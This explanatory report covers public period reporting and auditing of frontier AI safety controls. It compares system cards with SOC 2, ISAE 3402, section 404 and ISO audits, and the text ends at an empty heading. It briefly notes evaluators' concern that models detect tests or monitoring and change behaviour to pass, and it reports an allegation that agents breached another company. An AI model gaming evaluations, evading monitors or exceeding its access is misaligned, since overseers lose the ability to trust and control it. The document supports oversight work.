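# Public Reporting and Auditing of Frontier AI Safety Controls Over Time

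## What does it mean to report on safety controls over a period?

A period report on AI safety controls describes how well a company's safeguards worked between two dates, such as 1 January and 30 June. Auditors already write such reports about bookkeeping and data security. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly publish system cards instead, which describe a model's tests and safeguards when it is released. The details of how a developer reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Even a thorough system card is close to a point-in-time report, which covers the state of controls on one date.

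Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, limits the category to developers of general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. It excludes firms that build products on someone else's model, unless they significantly extend what the model can do.

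A safety control is a technical or organisational measure that a developer uses to prevent, detect or correct harm from a model. For example, a filter reads users' requests and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A monitor flags suspicious actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by running code) so that a person can review them. Developers also isolate test environments so that a model under test cannot reach the internet or another company's computers. Some controls are rules, such as a ban on releasing a model until staff have run certain tests and reviewed the results.

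Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort controls by where they act. They class filters as part of the model, monitoring as part of the systems around it, and release rules as part of the company's governance. They expect findings about model-level controls to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around them, and findings about governance to last longest. They did not measure this, and findings about governance can also go out of date quickly, for example if an executive waives a release rule.

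### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A developer that writes "our safeguards are effective" could mean any of four things.

A report on safety controls could make any of four claims. The first is that the model is safe. This is a claim about outcomes, and no single control can establish it. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. The second is that a control is well designed, so that it will stop or catch the harm in question if it runs as described. The third is that the control is in place, meaning that on a given day it exists and covers the systems it should. The fourth is that the control worked as designed every time it was needed throughout a stated period. Auditors call this operating effectiveness.

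Accountants routinely separate most of these. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) lists the design of controls, the description of a system at a point in time, and operating effectiveness as separate subjects that an auditor might examine.

In practice, too, one of these claims can be true while another is false. A release rule can be in the company handbook all year while staff ignore it in March. A filter can run without a break and still let dangerous requests through, since, as Gomez and colleagues point out, filters miss a measurable share of what they should catch. A year without incidents doesn't prove that a control worked, because a biological-weapons filter will also have a clean record if nobody tried to get past it. IAASB makes the same point about audits, noting that if nobody later finds an error in a company's accounts, the auditor may have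 done good work, or there may have been no error to find.

### A monitor that was off for 15 days

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent on 1 January with a monitor watching its actions. Before launch, engineers stage 200 cases of misbehaviour. The monitor flags 190 of them (95%), above the target of 90%, and the developer publishes the result in the system card. In August a software update cuts the monitor off from the agent's logs. Nobody notices for 15 days. Then an engineer reconnects it. On 31 December the developer repeats the launch test, and the monitor again flags 190 of the 200 cases.

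Everything in the system card was true. The design was sound, and the monitor was in place on 1 January and 31 December. But the claim that the monitor worked throughout the year is false, because the agent ran unmonitored for 15 days, about 4% of the year. If users gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, 1.5 million tasks were not reviewed.

To support the claim about the whole year, someone needs evidence from throughout it, such as a daily comparison of the number of actions the agent took with the number the monitor reviewed. Testing 2,000 staged cases at launch instead of 200 would have given the engineers a more precise detection rate for the monitor, but no information about August. A surprise inspection would probably have missed the gap too, since an inspector who picked a day at random would have had a 96% chance of finding the monitor running.

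The outage might have done no harm. The agent may have behaved well for those two weeks, or the developer may have used the logs to check every task afterwards. Readers can weigh these possibilities only if they know that the outage happened, when it began and how long it lasted.

The example is invented, but the kind of change it describes is ordinary. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes a developer makes around a model while leaving the model itself alone, such as swapping one filter for another, relaxing a threshold, giving the model a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. They argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They reason from how developers run these systems and give no measurements of how quickly findings go out of date, so "days or weeks" is best read as an informed warning.

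Assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single date, as the IAASB acknowledges. The auditor's conclusion about a process also ordinarily covers nothing after the period ends, so a clean report up to 30 June would not cover 1 July.

### The parts of an audit

An audit starts with someone who is responsible for what is being examined and who usually makes a claim about it. For AI safety controls, that is the developer, who might claim, "From 1 January to 31 December, our monitor reviewed every agent action within one hour." In some audits, the auditor measures the monitor's performance directly instead of checking the developer's claim, but the developer is still responsible for the monitor.

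Criteria are the stated standard against which the auditor judges the control. IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "robust monitoring" would not qualify. Its framework calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. Completeness is important in the monitor example. If the developer's only criterion were the share of staged misbehaviour that the monitor catches while running, the August outage would not lower the score. The developer would pass, and readers would not learn about the outage, which is the fact they most need.

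Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI systems, and none that are detailed enough for such an audit. An auditor can use criteria that a company has written for the purpose, but must first decide whether they are suitable.

Auditors gather evidence by inspecting records, watching a control in operation, repeating a procedure themselves and asking questions. IAASB treats evidence from outside the company as generally more reliable than the company's own, direct observation as better than secondhand accounts, and a record made at the time as better than someone's later recollection. An engineer's assurance that the monitor "was basically always on" is therefore weak evidence. The monitor's own logs are stronger, but their reliability depends on the controls that stop people from altering or losing them.

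An independent auditor has to examine all this. The auditor cannot be responsible for the control, and a financial or personal tie to the developer can bias the work or make readers doubt it. For example, staff from the consulting firm Accenture are to evaluate Anthropic's systems from inside the company, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

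An independent auditor can do little without access to evidence. Under IAASB's framework, if the audited company keeps an auditor from necessary evidence, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion and must qualify it or decline to conclude. AI assessors already argue about access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Critics objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

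Finally, an audit needs an intended user, meaning a reader other than the company that made the claim. The reader's decisions also determine which errors matter, because the IAASB counts a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence them. Fifteen days without a monitor might not matter to someone who uses the agent to tidy spreadsheets, but it would probably matter to a bank that lets the agent move money.

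### How sure is the auditor?

Auditors give their conclusions at one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, and the auditor states it positively, with wording such as "in our opinion, the monitor operated as described from 1 January to 31 December, in all material respects." Limited assurance is based on less work, and the auditor states it negatively, with wording such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the monitor failed to operate as described.

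Limited and reasonable assurance can sound alike to a casual reader. Under limited assurance, an auditor who asked a few managers about the monitor and compared some monthly totals could truthfully report that nothing had come to light, even though those checks had little chance of finding the gap in August. Limited assurance also ranges from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance, so readers need to look at what the auditor did as well as the label.

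Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test only a selection of cases, most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and they rely heavily on judgement. Under the IAASB framework, an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance merely because there is too little evidence. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, on which only the top two steps are meant to deal with deliberate deception by the developer.

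### Audits and model evaluations

Much of the outside scrutiny that AI models now get is evaluation, which is different from reporting on safety controls. Evaluators typically give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. They might find that a model can help with a cyberattack, or that it lies under pressure. Brundage and colleagues define evaluating as measuring or characterising something, and verifying as confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit, which can include both, is a systematic examination by a qualified party of a company's records, activities, technology and claims, done to give others assurance about them.

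The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some evaluators also look at a company's safety procedures. But even a good pre-release evaluation can't show whether safety controls keep working after release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could have learned much more in 20 days, but not whether a filter was running six months later.

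Testing AI models also raises a problem that financial auditors do not face. Evaluators told NPR they worry that models will detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. If that happens, even the launch-day result may make the model look safer than it is. Records of what a control did in ordinary use offer a partial check, though a model that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise when it is being monitored.

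Evaluation can still supply evidence for an audit. An auditor might have a specialist repeat the biological-weapons test against the live filter every month and add the twelve results to the file. At the end of 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues found outside assurance confined to narrow technical subjects: evaluations of particular models and safeguards, plus security certifications such as SOC 2 reports, which cover how a company protects data. They saw little evidence of assurance about company-wide organisational controls, or about whether developers follow their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which risks they test for and which safeguards they apply.

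### Who would use a period report?

Business customers and government agencies have to decide whether to adopt a model, whether to renew the contract, and how much to let the model do unsupervised. Few can inspect a frontier developer themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that with a shared independent assessment, each buyer wouldn't have to. A customer who learned of the August outage might keep the agent and add a monitor of its own.

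A developer's board needs much the same information so that it can delay a release, pay for more monitoring staff or ask why nobody noticed a problem for two weeks. Many frontier developers have committed to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that these developers must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and report the results to the board or its equivalent.

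Insurers have to decide whether to cover a developer and at what price. Some exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to quantify. A policy normally runs for a fixed term, so a record of how often controls failed during the last term is more useful to an underwriter than a description of the controls at launch.

Regulators would use period reports to decide whether a company kept its commitments and whether to investigate. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. No court has tested this allegation yet, but it concerns a pattern over time, so neither side could settle it by producing a system card.

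Members of the public have fewer decisions to make directly, but they can choose which products to use and which laws to support, and journalists and researchers can check a company's promises for them. OpenAI has accepted part of this case, saying that public reporting from independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk. ITPro reported that OpenAI's outside assessors would look at how well safeguards work "over longer periods of time". OpenAI linked the plan to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

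It is harder to say how strongly these groups want period reports. Brundage and colleagues cite insurers' exclusions and investors' growing interest in AI risk, but they mostly discuss what such readers would gain from audits and give little evidence of what the readers have asked for. Their contributors also include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors. The argument may still be right, but some of the people making it work for organisations that would do the auditing.

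## How do financial and security auditors report on controls over a period?

A company that pays another firm to run its payroll or store its data depends on controls it can't see. To avoid answering the same questions from every customer's auditor, many suppliers hire one independent accountant to examine their controls, then give customers the accountant's report. In the United States, most of these are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow professional standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

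A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements. For example, a payroll firm that pays its customers' taxes late can leave them owing interest and penalties. A SOC 2 report covers controls over a system's security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. SOC 2 is the closer model for AI safety controls because it deals with how a company runs a technical system.

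Each comes as Type 1 or Type 2. In a Type 1 report, the auditor concludes whether the supplier described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor answers those questions for a whole period and also concludes whether the controls operated effectively throughout it.

### What is in a SOC 2 report?

The supplier writes a description of the system, covering its servers, software, staff, data and procedures. Its managers also assert in writing that the description is accurate, that the controls are suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, that the controls worked. The auditor then gives an opinion on each of those claims. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Department of Labor's website. Any exceptions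 appear in that description.

The AICPA publishes two sets of criteria for SOC 2. One covers what the supplier's description must contain. The other, the trust services criteria, covers the controls in fairly general terms. For example, one criterion is that a supplier removes people's access once they are no longer authorised. Each supplier writes its own controls to meet it, such as checking the list of users every quarter. Two suppliers can meet the same criterion with quite different controls, so a customer who knows only that a supplier "has a SOC 2" doesn't know how often it checks the list.

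### METR's report as of 1 August 2025

METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Developers trust it with secrets, sometimes including the existence of an unreleased model. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a SOC 2 Type 1 report on the computer platform where METR runs its tests. The report covers METR's own security and does not assess the safety of any AI model.

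Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida, signed the opinion on 16 December 2025, but the opinion applies to 1 August, 137 days earlier. The auditor concluded that METR's description matched the platform on that date, and that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". This condition is standard in a Type 1 report, and it means the auditor did not conclude that the controls were working, even on 1 August.

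METR's managers assert the same two things. Their description defines the system as including the servers that run the tests and the databases that store results, but not developers' experimental environments, so the report would not cover a weakness in those environments.

The last part lists METR's controls under the criteria for security, which is the only one of the five categories that METR chose to cover. For example, managers review users' access every quarter, new employees complete security training within 30 days, and software changes need authorisation, testing and review before they go into use. Many controls appear more than once because one control can serve several criteria, so the list has more entries than there are separate safeguards. METR lists its scans for software vulnerabilities under eight criteria.

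No tests or results appear beside these controls. For example, METR's procedure is to remove departing employees' access within three days, but a reader can't tell whether METR ever missed that deadline.

METR also added two notes about the months after 1 August. It had changed the main software it uses to run evaluations, and it had had no significant incidents. Customers would want to know both things, but they are METR's own statements about days that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover. (One sentence describes the examination as running "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like wording left over from a Type 2 template.)

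### What would a Type 2 report add?

Suppose METR commissioned a Type 2 report for August 2025 to July 2026. The auditor could examine all four quarterly access reviews. For departing staff, the auditor could compare each person's last day with the date on which METR closed the account. If eight people left and one kept access for 12 days, the report would list eight cases tested and one exception, ideally with the cause. (These numbers are invented.)

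ISAE 3402, the international counterpart of the SOC 1 standard, contains detailed rules for this kind of testing. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces its text. The standard covers only controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so an auditor couldn't issue an ISAE 3402 report on a biological-weapons filter. But it offers some guidance to auditors who examine other controls under a broader standard, ISAE 3000.

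Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must test the controls that the supplier's objectives depend on, and must do more than ask managers about them. If a control leaves no record, the auditor may have to watch it operate at various times during the period. A later section covers how many cases to test and how to choose them.

The supplier's description must include relevant changes during the period. The standard recommends that auditors report exceptions in a control even if the supplier later dropped it from the description. A supplier may not avoid a likely finding of failure by removing the objective from the audit partway through. Without rules like these, a company could hide failures from part of the period by rewriting the description.

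Managers need their own grounds for asserting that the controls worked, such as regular internal checks, and can't just rely on the auditor's tests. Assertions can still become a formality. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, which explains how the board settled its rules, records one respondent's worry that suppliers would produce "boilerplate".

ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to report every exception found in testing, with its nature and the number of cases tested, even if the supplier still met its objective. This is because an exception that looks minor to the auditor might be important to a particular customer. When American standard-setters proposed a matching rule, the GAO, the US government's audit agency, objected that reporting exceptions in a process nobody relied on would add "confusing and unnecessary detail". That objection is fair for a redundant bookkeeping check but weaker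 for AI safety controls, because customers' uses differ so much that the auditor can't easily know which exceptions they will care about.

Type 2 reports usually cover at least six months. An auditor may accept a shorter period if, for example, the system is new or the supplier has changed its controls so much that one report can't sensibly cover both versions. The British IT services firm ANS started with a six-month report, *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023), which covers 1 February to 31 July 2023. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2024, so the two reports cover 18 months without a gap.

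### When the auditor can't give a clean opinion

Auditors can issue several things instead of a clean opinion. A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" a stated problem. An adverse opinion is unfavourable overall. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually because evidence is missing.

The sample reports in ISAE 3402 include a case much like the monitor that was off for 15 days. A programming error stops a company's program from matching loan payments against its records between two dates. The auditor qualifies the opinion and gives both dates, so readers can see which days were affected. The auditor also concludes that the company missed its objective during that time and reports that the program worked after the repair.

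In another sample, a computer error deleted the records for part of the period. The program may have worked perfectly, but the auditor can't test those days and again qualifies the opinion. Similarly, an AI developer that lost its monitor's logs couldn't support a claim about the missing days, even if the monitor had no outage.

### Section 404 and the last day of the year

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002, introduced a different kind of report. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that these controls are meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable and follow accounting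 rules.

The auditor's opinion applies to one date, normally the last day of the financial year. Readers can mistake it for a verdict on the whole year because it appears in an annual report and the auditor works on it for months. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets the rules for this audit. Its *AS 2201* (2007) requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the controls worked for long enough to support a conclusion about the year-end date, and that period may be shorter than the year.

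If a company replaces a faulty control in September and the new one runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor needn't test the old one for this opinion. The company could get a clean opinion even though the old control didn't work for eight months. Under the same format, the AI monitor could get a clean opinion as of 31 December despite its outage.

Investors have some protection against this, because the same firm also audits the accounts, which cover the full year. To rely on a control in that audit, the auditor needs evidence that it operated throughout the period in question. If the control didn't, the auditor can test more of the underlying figures directly. AI developers have no annual accounts of safety outcomes for an auditor to check, so anyone who used a year-end opinion for AI would need other evidence about the rest of the year.

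### Material weakness

In a section 404 audit, auditors look for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a failing in the controls, or a combination of failings, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught in time. A weakness can be material even if no error has occurred. An auditor who applied the same test to the AI monitor would ask what the monitor could have missed during the outage, and whether another control was precise enough to catch it.

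Under PCAOB rules, if even one material weakness exists on the year-end date, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion and cannot call the controls "effective except for" that weakness. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim an opinion.

The auditor reports less serious failings in writing to managers, and the more important ones to the board's audit committee, but investors don't see them. The PCAOB tells auditors not to state that they found no such failings, because they did not set out to find them all. The public gets an overall conclusion with few details, while the smaller group allowed to read a SOC 2 Type 2 report sees each exception the auditor's tests found.

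US securities rules partly cover the time between year-ends by requiring public companies to disclose, each quarter, any change in their financial controls that has materially affected those controls or is reasonably likely to. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the filing. Auditors don't give a quarterly opinion on the controls. But if an auditor finds during the annual audit that the company's disclosure about fourth-quarter changes is wrong, and managers and the audit committee don't deal with it properly, the auditor should explain the problem in the audit report.

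Investors can thus learn in May that a company replaced an important control in March. But a company can't disclose a lapse it hasn't noticed, so quarterly filings would have omitted the monitor's outage until an engineer discovered it.

A company that receives an adverse opinion can have an auditor confirm a fix without waiting a year. The SEC, the US securities regulator, lists a separate standard, AS 6115, for reporting on whether an earlier material weakness still exists.

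### Filling the gaps between tests and reports

Because auditors can't test every control on 31 December, they often test some earlier, perhaps in September, and then do roll-forward testing to check whether the results still hold at year-end. How much more evidence they need depends on the risk, the strength of the earlier test, the time left and the chance that the controls have changed significantly. When the risk is low, the PCAOB allows auditors to rely on inquiry alone. That might be enough for an approval rule that hasn't changed in years, but it would be hard to justify for an AI filter that engineers adjust every week.

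Under ISAE 3402, good results from earlier periods don't justify less testing in the current one, though bad results may justify more. The PCAOB, by contrast, lets auditors reduce testing when past results and a lack of changes suggest lower risk. It also tells them to vary the tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

For fully automated controls, the PCAOB allows benchmarking. The auditor tests a program once. In later years, if the program hasn't changed and the company still has good controls over changes and access, the auditor can conclude without repeating the test that the program still works. The auditor must eventually test it again, partly because the data around it can change. The PCAOB gives the example of a program written on the assumption that every amount is positive, which stops being effective when negative amounts arrive. An unchanged AI filter can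 similarly become less effective when people find new ways around it.

A supplier's report can also end before its customer's financial year does. If a payroll firm's report runs to 31 July and the customer's year ends on 31 December, nobody has audited the payroll firm's controls for the last five months. The supplier may send a bridge letter, in which its managers state whether the controls have changed materially since the reporting period ended. Bridge letters usually cover about three months or less. They are useful but weak evidence, because no auditor has tested the managers' statements.

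For that reason, the customer's auditor shouldn't rely on a letter alone if the gap is long. The auditor should ask the customer about any errors and about changes in the supplier's staff, its contracts and the data it sends. If the risk is high enough, the auditor may go to the supplier and test the controls.

Auditors also have to consider subsequent events, which happen after the period ends but before the report is finished. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who learns of one has to work out whether it reveals a problem that already existed at year-end or a new one. If evidence emerges in February that a control was already materially weak on 31 December, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, but if a serious failure began in February, the auditor adds an explanatory paragraph instead. ISAE 3402 likewise requires auditors to ask suppliers about important events up to the date of the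 report, and to disclose any the supplier has left out that they know about. After that date, the auditor has no duty to keep checking.

### Yearly visits for ISO certificates

A certification body audits a company against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and, if the company passes, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once in each of the next two years for a smaller surveillance audit. Before the certificate expires, the certification body carries out a fuller audit to decide whether to renew it.

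At each visit, the auditors look at records from the months since the last one and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. They can require corrections, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. But the certificate only confirms that the company's management system meets the standard. It includes no opinion on whether each control worked throughout the three years, and the public normally doesn't see the tests or the failings. A customer who looked at the certificate in September couldn't tell from it that a control had broken in April and been repaired in June.

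### Whose controls are they?

Most suppliers rely on other suppliers. METR, for example, runs its platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), so Amazon guards the buildings and destroys old equipment. METR used what auditors call the carve-out method, which means it names the types of control it expects AWS to have, but Insight Assurance did not examine them. Instead, METR's managers review AWS's own SOC 2 report every year. Someone who wants assurance about the whole chain has to read both reports and check that their dates and services match.

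Under the inclusive method, the same audit also covers the supplier's supplier, which has to describe its controls so the auditor can test them. According to ISAE 3402, this is generally practical only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. A company may switch to the carve-out method midway through the audit if it can't get the auditor access to its supplier.

Some responsibility can also fall on the customer. A supplier may design its system assuming that customers will, for example, cancel their former employees' passwords, but the auditor doesn't test whether they do. The same issue would arise for an AI developer when a business customer connects a model to its own tools and has to limit what the model can do with them.

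Another AICPA format, the SOC for Cybersecurity report, doesn't allow carve-outs. It covers a whole organisation's programme for managing cybersecurity risks. The organisation's managers are responsible for every control in the programme, including those that outside firms operate, and must cover them all in their description. This format would suit a frontier developer that rents its computing power, since the developer couldn't leave out the cloud provider's controls.

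### Who may read the report?

A SOC 2 report is restricted to certain readers, including customers, potential customers, business partners and regulators who know enough to interpret it. Insight Assurance says that nobody else should use METR's report, although METR has posted it on its website. ANS has also posted its reports online, with pages marked "Proprietary and Confidential".

The restriction makes sense because readers could draw the wrong conclusion from an exception if they don't know what the control was for or what other controls backed it up. A detailed account of a company's defences may also help an attacker. But the restriction excludes most of the people who might read a public report on AI safety.

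A SOC 3 report is for general readers. It covers much the same subject as a SOC 2 report but leaves out the detailed test results, according to Open Exam Prep's *SOC 1, SOC 2, SOC 3, and Cybersecurity Reports*, a study guide for accountants. Companies can also use it in marketing, according to AICPA's brochure *Service Organization Control Reports*. Readers get the auditor's opinion, so they would learn of a failure serious enough to change it, but not of an exception that the auditor found and judged tolerable. SOC for Cybersecurity reports are also for general readers and contain an opinion without a list of tests.

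People who can't see the tests have to put more trust in the auditor who did them. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC compliance services, according to its *System and Organization Controls* web page.

| Format | Date or period | Level of assurance | Who may read it | How failures appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | One date | Reasonable, on description and design only | Customers, partners and other informed parties | A modified opinion if the description or design is materially wrong; no tests of operation |
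| SOC 2 Type 2 | A period, often 6 to 12 months | Reasonable, including on operation | Customers, partners and other informed parties | Exceptions beside each test; a modified opinion if they are serious enough |
| SOC 1 or ISAE 3402, Type 1 | One date | Reasonable, on description and design only | Customers and their auditors | A modified opinion; no tests of operation |
| SOC 1 or ISAE 3402, Type 2 | A period, ordinarily at least 6 months | Reasonable, including on operation | Customers and their auditors | Exceptions beside each test; a modified opinion if they are serious enough |
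| SOC 3 | Usually a period | Reasonable | Anyone | A modified opinion only; no list of exceptions |
| SOC for Cybersecurity | Usually a period | Reasonable | Anyone, unless the auditor restricts it | A modified opinion only; no list of tests |
| Section 404 audit | The last day of the financial year | Reasonable | Anyone | An adverse opinion that identifies each material weakness; lesser failings stay private |
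| Quarterly disclosure of control changes | One quarter | None from an auditor | Anyone | Only as material changes that the company knows about |
| Bridge letter | From the end of a report's period to the date of the letter | None from an auditor | Customers who receive it | Only if the supplier's managers mention them |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Certification, not an assurance opinion | Anyone may see the certificate; the audit reports are normally private | Corrections that the public doesn't see; suspension or withdrawal in serious cases |

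## How well have recurring audits of controls worked?

Auditors are supposed to report serious control failures. To learn how often they do, researchers need cases where another source shows that controls failed, such as a company's corrected accounts, a press leak or a regulator's investigation. In many of those cases, the auditor had reported that the controls were effective.

### Did section 404 reports warn investors?

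When a US public company finds a material error in accounts it has already published, it issues a restatement. If weak controls let the error through, the company's section 404 report should have disclosed the weakness. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) examined the reports that restating companies with known control weaknesses had filed with their original accounts. Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness. The others, and their auditors, had reported that controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

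A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015), 134 of them (20%) had reported an internal control weakness before they announced the restatement. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged one only afterwards. So 30% of the 448 companies that ever acknowledged a weakness did so before announcing the restatement.

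These figures don't show that auditors miss 70% of weaknesses, because they cover only companies that later restated their accounts. As an invented example, suppose 100 companies have serious weaknesses. Auditors find 60, which the companies repair before any error reaches the accounts, and 20 of the other 40 later restate. A researcher who studied only those 20 would find that none had given a warning, even though auditors had caught the weaknesses at 60 of the 100 companies. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. It's also easier to call a control weak once the error is known.

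Still, companies with a weakness in their controls were less likely to report it if they were larger, needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report it if their auditors put in more effort. This suggests that weaknesses went unreported partly because auditors gathered too little evidence and partly because of their fees, although the study shows only correlations.

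Companies also didn't seem to benefit from disclosing weaknesses. Rice, Weber and Wu found that, among companies that restated their accounts, penalties were more likely for those that had previously reported weaknesses than for those that had not. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, they also found no enforcement of section 404, even in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. Perhaps disclosing a weakness makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance later. Punishing disclosed failures more than hidden ones gives managers a reason to hide them, and an AI developer deciding whether to publish exceptions could face the same incentive.

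### Do audits reduce errors?

A section 404 audit could prevent errors even if its public report is a poor warning, because managers may fix controls before the auditor arrives. Researchers have tested this by comparing larger companies with smaller ones, which were exempt at first. *Section 404 Compliance and Financial Reporting Quality* (Nagy, 2010) found that companies that had to comply were less likely to issue materially misstated accounts. But managers at the smaller companies didn't yet have to assess their controls either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the audit from the effect of the managers' own assessments.

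Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) came closer to isolating the auditor's effect in *The benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*. They studied small companies whose managers had to assess controls but whose auditors didn't have to give an opinion. They estimated that between 2007 and 2014 these companies saved $388 million in audit fees but lost $719 million in earnings because weaknesses weren't fixed. They also estimated that a $935 million fall in the companies' market value was delayed because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. These estimates suggest the audits would have been worth their fees, but they depend on a statistical guess about which companies had weaknesses they didn't report.

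Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008) found that share prices fell when companies disclosed weaknesses that no auditor had checked, but not when the disclosure came with a section 404 audit. One explanation is that auditors who must sign an opinion become cautious and report weaknesses that don't matter much. This explanation is compatible with Rice and Weber's findings, since auditors can miss serious weaknesses even when they report many minor ones.

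### Who checks the auditors?

The PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the accounts, the controls over financial reporting or both. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest US firms:

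| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the deficiency rate across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. Inspectors choose most of the public company audits they review because those audits look risky, so the rates don't estimate the share of all public company audits that are deficient.

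The audit profession replies that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors found about 39 of the 312 audits they inspected at the six firms in 2025 deficient, but Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 led to a restatement. That is a fair point about harm to investors, but it doesn't show that the audits were reliable. If an AI monitor happened to work all year, an auditor who never looked at its logs could sign a clean opinion that was true but that nobody should have relied on.

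The sudden improvement in 2025 has also raised doubts about the inspection results. The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% to 8% in one year. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that earlier trends would have predicted 14% to 17%. He puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000, a figure he calculated with an AI model and then checked. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the figure can't show whether audits improved or regulators became more lenient.

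Kramer suspects that the regulators had a role in the results. The SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings before publication, and the four reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, which might mean that some firms did so. He concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which is also possible, though the firm has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

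Kramer thinks the PCAOB's board may have removed deficiencies that its staff proposed to report or, somewhat less probably, the SEC may have overturned them. In either case, the problem would be a lack of independence among the officials who decide what gets published, not the inspectors' evidence or competence. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility, because US law keeps the draft findings secret.

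### Facebook and the missing leak

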